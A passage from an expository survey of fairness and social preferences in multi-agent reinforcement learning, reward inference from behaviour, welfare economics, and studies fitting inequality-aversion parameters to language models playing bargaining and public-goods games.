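| Social value orientation, true rewards | 1,405 ± 316 | 65 | 5 |
| Social value orientation, estimated, in the policy update | 1,205 ± 39 | 210 | 84 |
| Inequality-averse, true rewards | 964 ± 107 | 178 | 96 |
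| Inequality-averse, estimated, with look-ahead | 1,353 ± 93 | 270 | 252 |

The *collective return* is the sum of the agents' returns. *Nash welfare* is their geometric mean. Mohamed and colleagues add 1 to each return before taking the mean and subtract 1 afterwards, so that a single zero return does not make the whole result zero. If five agents share 1,530 apples equally, their Nash welfare is 306. If one gets nothing and the other four share the apples equally, it falls to about 116.

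The benevolent agents with true rewards produced the most but had a Nash welfare of only 70. Their poorest agent earned nothing, and the two poorest did 96 percent of the cleaning, while the richest ate a third of the apples and cleaned almost nothing. A benevolent agent has no incentive to change this arrangement, even if it does the cleaning, because it is rewarded for the apples whoever eats them.

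In the inequality-averse group with estimated rewards, each agent ate about a fifth of the apples and did roughly its share of the cleaning. This group produced about 12 percent less than the benevolent one, which could be due to chance. The difference in Nash welfare is far too large to be explained by chance.

The small loss in production from equal sharing may be specific to groups of five. With three agents, the same type of group produced about a third less than the most productive one, and with seven it produced 61 percent less.

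Among the inequality-averse agents, only those with estimated rewards had the look-ahead, so the results also don't show that agents do better without the true rewards. Mohamed and colleagues report that the look-ahead doubled production in this game, so without it the agents with estimated rewards would have made roughly 680 apples, fewer than the 964 made by the agents with true rewards. A fair comparison would give both groups the look-ahead.

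They made that comparison only in a harder version, where each agent sees a 15-by-15 window, as in Hughes and colleagues' experiments. There, cooperation collapsed among inequality-averse agents that used the look-ahead, and they earned nothing in Cleanup, whether they had true or estimated rewards. Without the look-ahead, those with true rewards earned 573 apples and those with estimated rewards earned 111. The reward estimates remained accurate, but the critic had to judge positions in parts of the map that the agent could not see, so the agents reacted to gaps that did not exist. Benevolent agents that used estimates in the policy update still earned about 1,280 apples. Using estimates in the policy update is the safer design for agents with a limited view, which includes nearly any agent outside a simulation.

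### Fights and monopolies in Harvest

In Harvest, seven inequality-averse agents with true rewards ended with a collective return of −1,935. Only fines, at 51 points each, can push a group's return below zero, and agents that dislike being behind fine whoever is ahead.

The average does not show how the runs differed. Its 95 percent interval is ±4,576, which matches what eight runs would produce if seven ended near zero and one ended at about −15,500. That run would have had about 300 hits in a 1,000-step episode. In the others, the agents seem to have eaten almost nothing, which fits Mohamed and colleagues' description of agents that either stopped harvesting or fired at one another.

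This result seems to contradict Hughes and colleagues, who found that dislike of being behind helped in Harvest even when only one agent in five had it, but the newer experiment used seven agents instead of five, a different map, a view of the whole map and another learning algorithm. With more agents, each has more others to fall behind, and a hit puts its target another 50 points behind everyone else. If the target also dislikes being behind, it now has a strong reason to fire back. A lone averse agent cannot start such a feud, because no other agent has this reason to fire back. No experiment has shown which of the differences explains the conflicting results.

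The inequality-averse agents with estimated rewards avoided the fights and earned 271, but tuning had given them a weaker dislike of being behind, so the estimates may not have contributed to this result.

In Harvest, Nash welfare can also mislead. Benevolent agents with true rewards earned a total of 657, but one agent took about 560 of it, so their Nash welfare was only 6. Selfish agents earned a total of 211 but had a Nash welfare of 30, because they split it about equally. A control group whose agents ignored one another and only had their own rewards rescaled had the highest Nash welfare, 42, so a designer who looked only at that measure would have mistaken this group for the most cooperative.

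### Taking turns at an unpleasant job

Some jobs cannot be shared within an episode. In a third game, Escape Room, at least three of five agents must pull a lever together, losing 1 reward each, before the others can leave through a door and gain 10 each. The best possible total is 2 × 10 − 3 = 17. Several types of agent reached this total, but the same three agents pulled the lever in every episode.

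To spread the burden, Mohamed and colleagues gave each agent a record of everyone's estimated returns in past episodes and reduced the agent's reward for its gains when it had been ahead. With inequality-averse agents, the worst-off member went from losing 1 point per episode to gaining 1.27. The group's collective return fell from 17 to 13.1, but its Nash welfare rose.

The group loses those 4 points because its members do not agree on whose turn it is. Each pulls the lever at the first step with a probability of about 0.35, independently of the others, so exactly three pull only 10 × 0.35³ × 0.65² = 18 percent of the time. Giving the agents an accurate shared ledger hardly helped, because knowing who had pulled the lever before did not settle who would pull it this time.

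### Apples that are worth twice as much

In all these games, an apple is worth the same to every agent. Mohamed and colleagues also ran a version of Cleanup in which two of the five agents earned 2 points per apple and the other three earned 1. If agents judge others' rewards by their own, a 1-point agent in this version credits a 2-point agent with half of what it received, and a 2-point agent credits a 1-point agent with double.

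These mistakes did no visible harm. Among the inequality-averse agents, the poorest member earned 224 with estimated rewards and 117 with true ones. But the agents given true rewards did not make use of them. In every group, the 2-point agents ate about as many apples as the others and finished with about twice the return. So the experiment cannot show whether wrong estimates would mislead an agent that did respond to differences in reward.

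It is not obvious how such an agent should respond. Suppose the group has 300 apples to divide:

| Goal | Apples for each 2-point agent | Apples for each 1-point agent | Collective return |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest collective return | 150 | 0 | 600 |
| Equal returns | 37.5 | 75 | 375 |
| Highest Nash welfare | 60 | 60 | 420 |

The last row uses the geometric mean without the added 1. The 2-point agents get all the apples if the goal is a high total, because each apple gives them more points, but they get the fewest if the goal is equality, because they need fewer apples to reach the same number of points.

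Both answers assume that a point for one agent is comparable with a point for another. That comparison has a definite answer here because the experimenters chose the numbers, but it usually has none between people. If an agent is rewarded only for apples, doubling all its rewards does not change which policy is best for it. Someone watching a selfish agent therefore cannot tell whether apples matter twice as much to it or its designer used a different scale. An observer also cannot tell from two people's identical choices whether the outcomes matter more to one of them, which is why economists have long been wary of adding up utilities.

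The division that maximizes Nash welfare does not depend on the scale of each agent's rewards, because doubling one agent's returns multiplies the Nash welfare of every possible division by the same factor. Inequality-averse agents that judge others by their own rewards also favour the same equal division, because each agent values every apple the same, whoever receives it. Equal numbers of apples therefore look equal to every agent, whatever their reward scales. Both rules ignore any real difference in need.

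Demir and colleagues instead compare agents' running totals after rescaling each one so that 0 is its lowest value so far and 1 is its highest. In their example, one of two prisoners gets five extra years in every outcome because of an earlier conviction. His best result is five years and the other prisoner's worst is three, so a direct comparison always makes him the victim, even when he is the one who defected. After rescaling, the two prisoners face identical numbers. In Harvest with unequal pay per apple, agents using rescaled totals shared the work of restraint, and the low earners no longer singled out the high earners.

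Rescaling assumes that the distance from worst to best matters equally to everyone, which is a moral judgement and not something that can be measured. Using each agent's own history can also make an agent that has always been poor look perfectly content, because an agent that has never had more than one apple scores a full 1 when it has one.

### Fairness in the objective itself

Other papers from 2026 build fairness into what the agents maximise, but let them use each other's rewards. Xu and colleagues have each agent maximise the logarithm of its own expected return plus α times the sum of the logarithms of the others'. (Here α is the weight on other agents, not a dislike of being behind.) When α is 1, every agent maximises the group's Nash welfare. The learning rule divides each agent's score by that agent's expected return, so an extra apple counts ten times as much when it goes to an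 agent that expects 2 apples as when it goes to one that expects 20.

In the prisoner's dilemma, mutual cooperation becomes an equilibrium once α reaches

(log *T* − log *R*)/(log *R* − log *S*)

where *T* is the payoff for defecting against a cooperator, *R* is the payoff for mutual cooperation and *S* is the payoff for cooperating alone. Nobody has to compare the players' units, because doubling all the payoffs leaves this threshold unchanged. But the zero point matters. With the payoffs used earlier (6, 4 and 0), *S* has no logarithm. Adding 1 to every payoff gives a threshold of 0.21, and adding 10 gives 0.40. With ordinary altruism, the threshold is 0.5 in both cases. A designer who uses logarithms therefore has to decide what counts as having nothing.

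Xu and colleagues tested this objective in Cleanup with seven agents, first with an α of 1. The group ended up eating about 120 apples per episode, compared with about 40 for agents that maximised the plain total. Only two of the agents in the plain-total group learned to harvest, and that group's Gini coefficient was near 0.8. When the researchers varied α, 0.7 gave the most apples, and 1 did worst on both production and equality. In other researchers' Cleanup experiments, described earlier, agents also did better when they cared somewhat less about others than about themselves.

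The threefold advantage probably overstates the benefit of the fair objective, because the agents that maximised the total may have needed more training. Xu and colleagues used episodes of only 100 steps and trained for 300,000 steps in total, whereas Mohamed and colleagues trained for 5 million, and the benevolent agents in the latter study became very productive. Xu and colleagues also acknowledge that they have no proof that their learning rules settle on an equilibrium.

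*Integrated Altruistic and Fairness Preference Induces Advanced Mutual Cooperation* uses a formula with separate settings for altruism and fairness. For two agents it is

*U* = [*a* × own^ρ + (1 − *a*) × other's^ρ]^(1/ρ)

where *a* is the weight on the agent's own expected return. A smaller ρ means more concern for equality. Suppose *a* is 0.5 and the agents can have either 9 and 1 or 4 each. If ρ is 1, the formula is an ordinary average, and the unequal division wins by 5 to 4. As ρ approaches 0 it becomes a geometric mean, and the equal division wins by 4 to 3. If ρ is extremely negative, only the poorer agent counts, and the equal division wins by 4 to 1. (The paper describes agents with a ρ of 0 as unconcerned about inequality, but in this formula that is true at 1.)

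With *a* at 0.3 and ρ at 0.2, a pair of agents in Cleanup earned 0.31 points per step, compared with 0.18 for pairs rewarded with the group's average and 0.14 for inequality-averse pairs. Both agents cleaned regularly in nine of ten runs, whereas under the group average, one agent cleaned and the other ate in all ten. Varying the two settings separately showed that altruism increased the amount of cleaning, while fairness spread it more evenly without much effect on the amount. These results all come from pairs, and two agents are much easier to keep equal than seven. Each agent in a pair can also trace most of its partner's gains to its own cleaning.

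In *Beyond Scalar Welfare*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues object to summarising fairness in a single number, because groups with the same Gini coefficient can differ in who is left behind and by how much. Instead, they set a band around the average, for example 10 percent either way, and record how far each agent falls outside it. Training then maximises the group's return subject to a limit on how unevenly these distances are spread, with a penalty that grows as long as the group exceeds the limit. In two cooperative tasks, neither a social dilemma, this measure of unfairness fell by about 20 to 60 percent with similar total returns.

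However, the measure has a serious flaw. It is zero whenever all agents are equally far outside the band, and it counts distance above the average the same as distance below. If half the agents have everything and the other half nothing, everyone is equally far from the average, so measured unfairness is zero. A one-sided version, used in one of the paper's proofs, would avoid this. The results also show why designers should check the worst-off agent directly. In a task where four agents shared one server, the method kept the server busy between 78 and 99 percent of the time, but the agent with the least access still got at most 5 percent on average.

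## Inferring what people care about from what they do

An agent that acts for real people needs to use their social weights rather than whichever weights make a group of agents do best, and the main evidence for people's weights is their behaviour. *Reward inference* means estimating a reward function from observed behaviour. Computer scientists usually call it inverse reinforcement learning, and *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2023) compares it to revealed preference in economics. The paper distinguishes copying behaviour from learning what someone wants. Any reward that reproduces a skilled driver's driving is enough to copy the driver, but an agent that is meant to pursue what someone wants in new situations needs the right reward.

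For either use, the observer needs a *behavioural model*, an assumption about how a person with a given reward acts. The simplest model assumes she always takes the best action. A common alternative, *Boltzmann rationality*, allows for mistakes by making the probability of each action proportional to exp(*kQ*), where *Q* is the long-run reward she can expect after that action and *k* measures how reliably she picks better actions. She chooses at random if *k* is zero and hardly ever errs if it is large. Nearly all reward inference assumes that people act almost optimally in some such sense, and that the observer already knows the general form of their reward.

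### One refused offer

Suppose a responder in an ultimatum game refuses an offer of 20 out of 100. An observer who assumes that she is selfish and never errs must conclude that she places zero or negative value on money. If he allows for errors and sets *k* at 0.1, someone who wants the money refuses it with probability 1/(1 + e²), or 12 percent, so he can explain the refusal as a mistake.

A second observer, who assumes inequality aversion, infers from the refusal that the responder's α is above 1/3, because accepting leaves her 60 behind and is worth 20 − 60α. A third observer thinks the responder does not mind inequality but is angry at the proposer. In Charness and Rabin's formula, misbehaviour lowers the weight she puts on the proposer's payoff by θ. If that weight is otherwise zero, accepting is worth 20(1 + θ) − 80θ = 20 − 60θ, so θ must be above 1/3. The thresholds are the same because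 both formulas put the same negative weight on the proposer's 80, though the weight comes from inequality in one and misbehaviour in the other.

Seeing her refuse the same offer again doesn't show whether she is averse to inequality or angry. Suppose an observer starts by giving equal probability to selfishness, inequality aversion with an α of 0.5, and anger with a θ of 0.5. When *k* is 0.1, an inequality-averse person and an angry person each refuse 73 percent of the time. The probability that she is selfish falls from 33 to 8 percent after one refusal and to about 1 percent after two, but inequality aversion and anger remain equally likely however often the observer repeats the experiment. If, after the first refusal, she accepts an offer of 20 chosen by dice, the probability of anger rises to 68 percent and that of inequality aversion falls to 21 percent.

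The readings also make different predictions about new situations. In the last two columns of this table, she can pay 10 to destroy 50 of the other person's money:

| Reading of the refusal | Dice offer her 20 of 100 | She has 50 and a lucky stranger has 100 | She has 100 and the proposer now has 50 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Selfish, made a mistake | Accepts | Does not pay | Does not pay |
| Inequality-averse, α above 1/3 | Refuses | Pays | Does not pay |
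| Angry, θ above 1/3 | Accepts | Does not pay | Pays, if still angry |

To test whether she simply doesn't want money, the observer can offer her 20 with nobody else involved.

If she refused because she was angry at the proposer, but her agent attributes the refusal to inequality aversion, the agent will do harm by spending her money to make lucky strangers poorer. Both motives are common and people differ, so the observer would have to run such tests on her rather than on a sample of other people.

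### The same agents in different groups

Villin and Dimitrakakis (2025), in *Inference of Altruism and Intrinsic Rewards in Multi-Agent Systems*, separate what an agent wants for itself from how much it cares about others. In their model, agent *i* in a group of *n* acts to increase

*R*ᵢ = *r*ᵢ + [λᵢ/(*n* − 1)] Σₖ *r*ₖ

The sum runs over the other members. The *intrinsic reward* *r*ᵢ depends on the state and the agent's own action, and λᵢ is its altruism level. An agent with a λ of 0 is selfish, one with a λ of 1 values the others' average reward as much as its own, and one with a negative λ gains when others lose. If every λ is −1, the rewards in the group always add up to zero. Agents know one another's intrinsic rewards, and each applies the same λ to all the others.

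Even an observer who knows every λ cannot identify the intrinsic rewards from a single group, because he cannot tell whether they include potential-based bonuses, which do not change an agent's behaviour. Villin and Dimitrakakis prove that watching each agent in two groups removes this ambiguity, provided that the different partners change the consequences of its actions enough. The observer can then recover every λ exactly and every intrinsic reward up to a constant. A wrong λ might fit one group if he also adjusted the intrinsic rewards, but the other group would need a different adjustment. One extra agent can be enough, because with *n* + 1 agents, three different groups of *n* give everyone at least two sets of partners.

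The theorem assumes that the observer knows the agents' policies exactly and that they are in a noisy equilibrium. For practical use, Villin and Dimitrakakis developed a method that first estimates the policies from limited data and then looks for rewards under which those policies are nearly optimal. They tested it on simulated agents in random three-player games with 512 states. The error in λ, scaled so that random guessing scores 1, fell from 0.352 with one group to 0.024 with four groups and the same total amount of data. For a second method, which assumes equilibrium throughout, the error fell only from 0.059 to 0.040. Its model of behaviour was correct for these agents, which probably explains why the extra groups helped it less.

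They also simulated a kitchen with three chefs, two of whom work each shift. One chef gets a reward for cooking, one for delivering and one for both. All three are selfish or slightly hostile, with a λ between −0.25 and 0. After watching them, the program replaces one chef with an AI partner that uses the inferred intrinsic rewards and whatever λ the designer chooses. The last column shows how far the remaining chef's results differ from those with a partner that knows the true rewards:

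| Data and method | Error in λ | Error in intrinsic rewards | Error in the chef's results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three groups, new method | 0.008 | 0.016 | 0.025 |
| One group, new method | 0.076 | 0.225 | 0.330 |
| One group, earlier method | 0.080 | 0.330 | 0.450 |

With the earlier method, raising the partner's λ did not help the chef and sometimes hurt, because the partner provided things the chef did not want. With three groups, the partner could help even though the program had never observed a helpful chef.

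The results in the first column are less impressive than they look. If random guessing means drawing λ from the range of −5 to 5 that the method allows, an error of 0.008 corresponds to a typical miss of at least 0.25, which is as wide as the range of the chefs' true values. This hardly matters for the AI partner, whose λ the designer sets, but it would matter to anyone trying to identify the hostile chefs.

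A constant λ also rules out inequality aversion and reciprocity. A responder who refuses 20 out of 100 must have a λ below −1/4, which means she would give up 1 unit of her own payoff to reduce anyone else's by 4, even if that person is poorer than she is or has been kind to her. Someone with an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25 acts as if their λ were −1/3 when they are behind and +1/3 when they are ahead. A program that estimates a single λ could classify this person as selfish. Villin and Dimitrakakis suggest letting altruism depend on the situation and on past actions, but they have not tested this, and none of their data came from people.

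### Small errors in the model of behaviour

No observer has a perfect model of how people act, and most of the theory on how much this matters dates from 2017 to 2024. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017), by Stuart Armstrong and Sören Mindermann, showed that an observer can't learn both the reward and the behavioural model from the same data by preferring the simplest explanation, the rule known as Occam's razor. The responder who refuses 20 may dislike the deal and choose well, or like it and reliably do the opposite of what she wants. Both explanations fit everything she does, so the observer has to assume something about her competence.

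Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied what happens if that assumption is slightly wrong. They measured the distance between two rewards from 0, when both rank all policies the same way, to 1, when the rankings are opposite. An error in *k* adds nothing to this distance because it only rescales the whole reward. The scale does matter to a researcher who fixes the value of money at 1, as Fehr and Schmidt do. From a refusal rate of 73 percent, the researcher would infer an α of 0.5 with *k* set at 0.1, and 0.67 with *k* set at 0.05.

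Errors in the discount factor are much worse. Even a tiny error can put the inferred reward at a distance of 0.5 or more from the true one. The cause is again potential-based bonuses. If the observer thinks the discount is 0.91, he cannot exclude a reward that contains the bonus 0.91Φ(*s*′) − Φ(*s*). But if the person's discount is 0.90, the bonus no longer cancels, and 0.01Φ(*s*′) is left over at every step. Because the potential Φ can be arbitrarily large, this remainder can outweigh everything she cares about. The same holds for small errors about how actions change the world.

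Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred reward. With *k* at 0.1, a responder accepts 50.25 percent of the time if accepting gains them 0.1, and 49.75 percent of the time if it loses them 0.1. An observer whose estimate of the acceptance rate is off by half a percentage point could mistake one case for the other.

Hong, Bhatia and Dragan (2022), in *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, were more optimistic. They too found a bad worst case, in which a person behaves almost as the model assumes and the inferred reward is still badly wrong. But to construct it, they had to make her deviate at exactly the actions the observer saw. They also proved that the expected squared error in the reward's parameters is at most proportional to the average error in the behavioural model, under a condition that rules out erratic responses. Roughly,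 the condition is that if someone prefers chocolate to vanilla, making chocolate more rewarding never leads her to prefer vanilla. Some simple navigation problems violate this condition. Still, small modelling errors did not cause large reward errors in their experiments with simulated biases and with human players of a moon-landing game.

Skalse and Abate fairly object to the measure because a small error in the parameters can still completely reverse them if they are small, as with the two responders who accept about half the time. The two sets of results are compatible, since one concerns what an observer can guarantee and the other what the observer can expect when the condition holds.

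The observer can also be wrong about which options a person considered. *Choice Set Misspecification in Reward Inference* (Freedman, Shah and Dragan, 2020) gives the example of a shopper who buys expensive peanuts in a flashy packet because she did not notice the cheap ones. A robot that assumes she saw both infers that she likes flashy packaging and paying more. In the paper's simulations, the typical mistake did no harm, but in the worst cases the robot inferred the opposite of the truth. Similarly, a responder who refuses 20 because she expects a second offer would mislead an observer who knows that there won't be one.

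Later work tries to weaken the assumptions. *Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes collecting behaviour on tasks where the reward is already known and training a program to predict the reward directly from behaviour. This might work for social preferences if somebody could label people's true rewards, but economists disagree about what those labels should be. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) drops the assumption that the observed person follows a fixed policy, which would help if some refusals come from people who are still learning the game. *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that when a person acts on a slightly wrong version of the true reward, the inferred reward transfers to new settings about as well as her own version would. The proof requires her choices to be somewhat random, because the randomness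 shows how strongly she prefers one action to another.

### Envy and revenge

Suppose the inference is correct and the responder does dislike getting less than the proposer. An agent that decides for both players can give her 20 and the proposer 80, or give both nothing. If the proposer is selfish and the agent maximises the sum of their Fehr-Schmidt utilities, the unequal division is worth 80 + 20 − 60α, where α measures how strongly she dislikes being behind. This is negative if α is above 5/3, so the agent would give up the whole 100 to keep her from getting less than the proposer. In Fehr and Schmidt's calibration, one person in ten has an α of 4.

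The economist John Harsanyi would not have counted her envy. In *Morality and the theory of rational behaviour* (1977), he defines the good of society as the sum or average of individual utilities, and holds that a person's own preferences are the final test of what is good for her. He then corrects these preferences in two steps. The first replaces her actual preferences with those she would have if she knew the relevant facts, reasoned carefully and were calm. In *Utilities, Preferences, and Substantive Goods* (1992), his example is someone who resents a stranger for looking like a bad teacher he once had. The same step would remove a responder's fury at a person for an offer that was chosen by rolling dice.

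The second step removes sadism, envy, resentment and malice, even if the first leaves them in place. Harsanyi argues that our duties to other people rest on goodwill towards them, and that goodwill towards one person cannot oblige anyone to help him hurt another out of ill will. An envious person still belongs to the moral community, but her hostile feelings do not count towards what is good for it.

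One difficulty is deciding which preferences to exclude. Harsanyi admits that he has no clear criterion for which interests are legitimate, and "resentment" covers both dislike of a lucky neighbour and anger at a cheat. Edge's *Antisocial Preferences* distinguishes spite, envy and malice from paying to punish someone who has broken a social norm. In *Ethical theory and utilitarianism*, the utilitarian philosopher R. M. Hare counts his strong desire not to be cheated among his interests, even if he never finds out that he was cheated. A designer who deletes every negative weight on other people's payoffs would therefore delete some concerns that utilitarians want to keep. To be more selective, she would have to know why each weight is negative, which she cannot learn from a single refusal.

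Another objection is that people need their resentment, because if a responder's agent accepts any offer, proposers will learn to offer her almost nothing. Harsanyi has a good answer, since his exclusion applies to what counts as a good outcome, and he judges strategies by their effects when everyone follows them. An agent can therefore refuse low offers because the practice makes proposers more generous, without counting the proposer's loss as a benefit. But such an agent has a reason to refuse only where refusals change what people offer, whereas one that copied the responder's anger would refuse anyway.

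Rabin takes the opposite view, that social welfare should include people's feelings about how others treat them as well as their material payoffs. He thinks that if someone leaves an exchange unhappy because the other party was unkind, economists should count her unhappiness when they judge the exchange's efficiency. He thinks it should count even when the stakes are too high for her feelings to change what she does.

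Rabin's model of a monopoly shows the difference this makes. Suppose an item costs nothing to produce and is worth 1 to the buyer. A designer who counts only money has no reason to prefer one price to another, because a sale creates a total gain of 1 at any price. In Rabin's model, a buyer who pays a price *p* also loses *p*/2 because he feels exploited. The total gain is then 1 − *p*/2, so a designer who counts feelings as well prefers the lowest price. The buyer will pay at most 2/3, the price at which his resentment exactly cancels his material gain of 1/3.

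One objection to counting feelings is that it rewards people for being easily offended and includes the satisfaction of revenge. Rabin notes that revenge can do harm as well as good, but his formula allows a compromise he does not discuss. Its fairness term, *g*(1 + *f*), is the sum of *g* and *gf*. When both players are unkind, *g* is the hurt of being treated badly and *gf* is the relief of retaliating. A designer could count *g* and leave out *gf*. The agent would then try to prevent unkind treatment but would get no credit for avenging it. This answers Harsanyi's objection to helping one person hurt another, though a buyer could still get a lower price by taking offence easily.

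### Counting fairness twice

A designer who includes social preferences in each person's utility may also choose a group objective that favours equality, and the same concern then enters twice. The economist Yew-Kwang Ng (1999), in *Utility, informed preference, or happiness*, describes the problem for altruism. He uses "welfare" for a person's own happiness and "utility" for everything she prefers. In his example, the first person cares only about his own welfare, while the second person's utility is her own welfare plus half of his:

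| Outcome | First person's welfare | Second person's welfare | Second person's utility | Total welfare | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| *x* | 2 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
| *y* | 6 | 2 | 5 | 8 | 11 |

Adding up utilities favours *y*, although *x* has more total welfare. This happens because the second person cares about the first, so the sum counts the first person's welfare one and a half times. Yet the second person herself prefers *x*. Ng concludes that the sum should include only welfare, because a sum of everyone's welfare already gives each person full weight.

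Inequality aversion can have a more wasteful effect. Suppose two people can have either 10 and 5 or 5 each, and both have an α of 0.5 and a β of 0.25. In the unequal division their utilities are 8.75 and 2.5:

| Group objective | 10 and 5 | 5 and 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of Fehr-Schmidt utilities | 11.25 | 10 |
| Nash welfare of the money | 7.07 | 5 |
| Nash welfare of Fehr-Schmidt utilities | 4.68 | 5 |

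Including fairness in only the utilities or only the group objective favours the unequal division, but including it in both favours throwing away 5, which makes nobody richer.

The best defence of the last row is that the utilities describe how badly off the poorer person is, while the geometric mean separately gives extra weight to whoever is worst off. If being behind really makes her miserable, she is worse off than her money suggests, so there is no double counting.

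Ng's paper offers a way to decide when this defence works. He distinguishes *minding*, where another person's situation changes how someone feels, from *concerning*, where it changes only what she prefers. Harsanyi, in 1995, excluded all preferences about what other people get, including kind ones. Ng excludes only those based on concerning. If lots are drawn to decide which of two similar people dies, and one of them has a loving family, most people would hope that she survives. Ng thinks the family's grief is a proper reason for this. To show that concern without feeling exists, he imagines someone who can save everyone else from hell by becoming slightly less happy, and who will then forget having made the choice. Most people would choose to save the others, although they would never feel good about it.

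By this test, the poorer person's envy belongs in her utility to the extent that she suffers from it. But her choices do not show how much she suffers, because she would refuse the same offers if she disapproved of inequality and felt nothing. Villin and Dimitrakakis's method does not separate suffering from disapproval, since it puts every effect of other people's rewards into λ. When their AI partner keeps a chef's intrinsic rewards and discards his λ, it ignores both his hostility, as Harsanyi would want, and any distress he feels about how his colleagues are doing. To include the distress, a designer would need evidence about feelings, such as the reports of happiness that Mehta and Shah used, as well as evidence about choices.

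## Language models that bargain and share for people

People who want a program to bargain for them will probably use a language model, and language models already behave as if they had social preferences. Developers train a model to predict text and then to give answers that people approve of. They don't specify how much weight it should give to a bargaining partner's money, but researchers can still fit an α and a β to its choices, as they do for people. A designer therefore has to find out how the model already treats others and change that behavior if its owner wants something different.

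### GPT-4o and human players

In *Aligning Large Language Model Agents with Rational and Moral Preferences*, Lu, Dhanda and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, nearly the same instructions that 112 people had received in an earlier experiment. The model played three games with six versions each, and played every version 50 times. The first game was a prisoner's dilemma in which the second player sees the first one's move. The second was a trust game, in which one player can invest money that grows, and the other decides whether to return some of it. The third was an ultimatum game with only two possible offers, one equal and one unequal.

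In the prisoner's dilemmas, GPT-4o cooperated 97 percent of the time when it moved first and matched a partner's cooperation 98 percent of the time. The human figures were 30 and 31 percent. Lu and colleagues then estimated the weights on being behind (α), on being ahead (β) and on acting as one would want everyone to act (κ):

| | GPT-4o | People |
|---|---|---|
| α | 0.04 | 0.16 |
| β | 0.61 | 0.24 |
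| κ | 0.05 | 0.10 |

They also observed that GPT-4o hardly responded to changes in the payoffs, and suggested that it might follow a rule of cooperating when possible. These games cannot distinguish such a rule from a high β. Leaving κ aside, a second mover should match cooperation if her β is at least the money she gives up by cooperating divided by the lead she avoids. This threshold runs from 0.08 to 0.56 in the six prisoner's dilemmas, so a player with a β of 0.61 would cooperate in all of them too. Telling the two explanations apart would require a game with a threshold above 0.61.

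Lu and colleagues also ran the same games with o3-mini and o4-mini, two small OpenAI models built for step-by-step reasoning. Cooperation fell almost to zero, although both models still accepted ultimatum offers. An owner who switched her delegate from one OpenAI model to another could therefore replace a very generous bargainer with a selfish one without changing her instructions.

### Separating preferences from mistakes

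Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, estimated what a model values together with how badly it pursues it. They tested Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B. Apart from a scaling factor, their utility function is

*U* = *m*[(1 − *a*)*X* + *aY*] − *q*|*X* − *Y*| + *vE*

*X* is the model's money, *Y* is its partner's money and *E* is an environmental outcome, such as the change in a shared stock. The weights *m*, *q* and *v* set the importance of money, equality and the environment. Their absolute values add up to 1, and a negative *q* means a preference for inequality. The altruism parameter *a*, between 0 and 1, is the share of the money weight placed on the partner's money.

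In Fehr and Schmidt's terms, this formula makes α equal to *q*/*m* − *a* and β equal to *q*/*m* + *a*. Because *a* cannot be negative, α cannot exceed β, although it does for the average person in the meta-analysis described earlier. The estimation would also make a competitive model, one whose utility rises when its partner earns less, look merely selfish.

Each game lasted one to five rounds. In every round, the model and a scripted partner each received 10 tokens and chose a number from 0 to 10. The prompt explained the rule the partner followed.

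- In the public goods game, they chose how much to contribute.
- In the collective-risk dilemma, they risked losing part of what they had kept if their joint contribution fell short of a threshold.
- In the common-pool dilemma, they chose how much effort to put into harvesting a shared stock, which collapsed if they ran it down too far.

An observer who ignores decision errors can get a model's preferences badly wrong. Suppose that in a two-round public goods game, each token given returns 0.4 to the giver and 0.8 to the other player, and the partner copies the model's previous move. The model loses 0.6 on each token it gives in the first round but gets 0.8 back in the second. A selfish model that plans ahead therefore gives everything in the first round, while a selfish model that considers only the current round gives nothing.

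An observer who assumes that models never look ahead will mistake the first model for an altruist with an *a* of at least 0.43. If he instead assumes that models plan perfectly, he will wrongly conclude that the second model would accept a loss to keep its partner from gaining, because that model's token would have left both players 0.2 better off.

Abels and colleagues allow for both kinds of planner, and for models that discount later rounds, choose imprecisely among good actions, repeat their last action or occasionally pick at random. They look for the combinations of preferences and errors that make the observed choices most likely. Across 500 scenarios per game, their joint model of preferences and errors predicted held-out choices better than a version that assumed near-perfect decisions. They acknowledge that more than one combination can fit the same choices, a problem Armstrong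 and Mindermann had identified for reward inference in general.

### Generous in tests and selfish in games

Abels and colleagues also gave the models 15 short tests of the kind that economists and psychologists use on people, such as choosing between ways to divide tokens with someone else. Without instructions on what to value, all three models weighted the other person's money about as heavily as their own (*a* of roughly 0.5). But in all three games, their estimated *a* was close to zero. Their weight on the environment was also lower in the games, and their weight on equality was near zero throughout.

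The difference affects what a delegate does. In the public goods example, a model with an *a* of 0.5 would contribute every token even in the last round, while a model with an *a* of 0 would contribute none. Abels and colleagues checked last rounds because planning cannot affect them. In every game, all three models kept more money for themselves than their test answers predicted. The gap was largest for Muse Glimmer and Qwen in the public goods game.

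The tests were themselves choices, some of which required the model to give up tokens, so the gap between endorsing a fairness norm and acting on it could be even wider. It's unclear what caused the gap Abels and colleagues found. One possible cause is that the games made several goals compete at once. Another is that a partner who follows a printed rule may seem less like a person who could use the money. The researchers also used only one wording for each game, so they could not rule out that the phrasing affected the results.

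Unlike a person, a language model that gives up tokens loses nothing, because it never receives any. When Lu and colleagues raised the stated value of a point from 50 cents to $5,000, GPT-4o's choices stayed the same, whereas people in ultimatum games refuse fewer offers as the stakes rise. When a model bargains for someone, that person bears the losses from its generosity and its refusals.

Choices in one game predicted choices in another better than questionnaire answers did. Abels and colleagues used the preferences and errors they had estimated in one game, without adjustment, to predict play in the others. The predictions usually matched or beat those of a benchmark based on the priorities in the model's instructions and the assumption that the model followed them almost perfectly. Estimates from the collective-risk dilemma worked best. Those from the common-pool dilemma predicted the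 distribution of payoffs in the public goods game less accurately than the benchmark did. An owner who wants to predict her delegate's behavior should therefore rely more on watching it play a similar game than on its questionnaire answers.

### What people accept from a delegate

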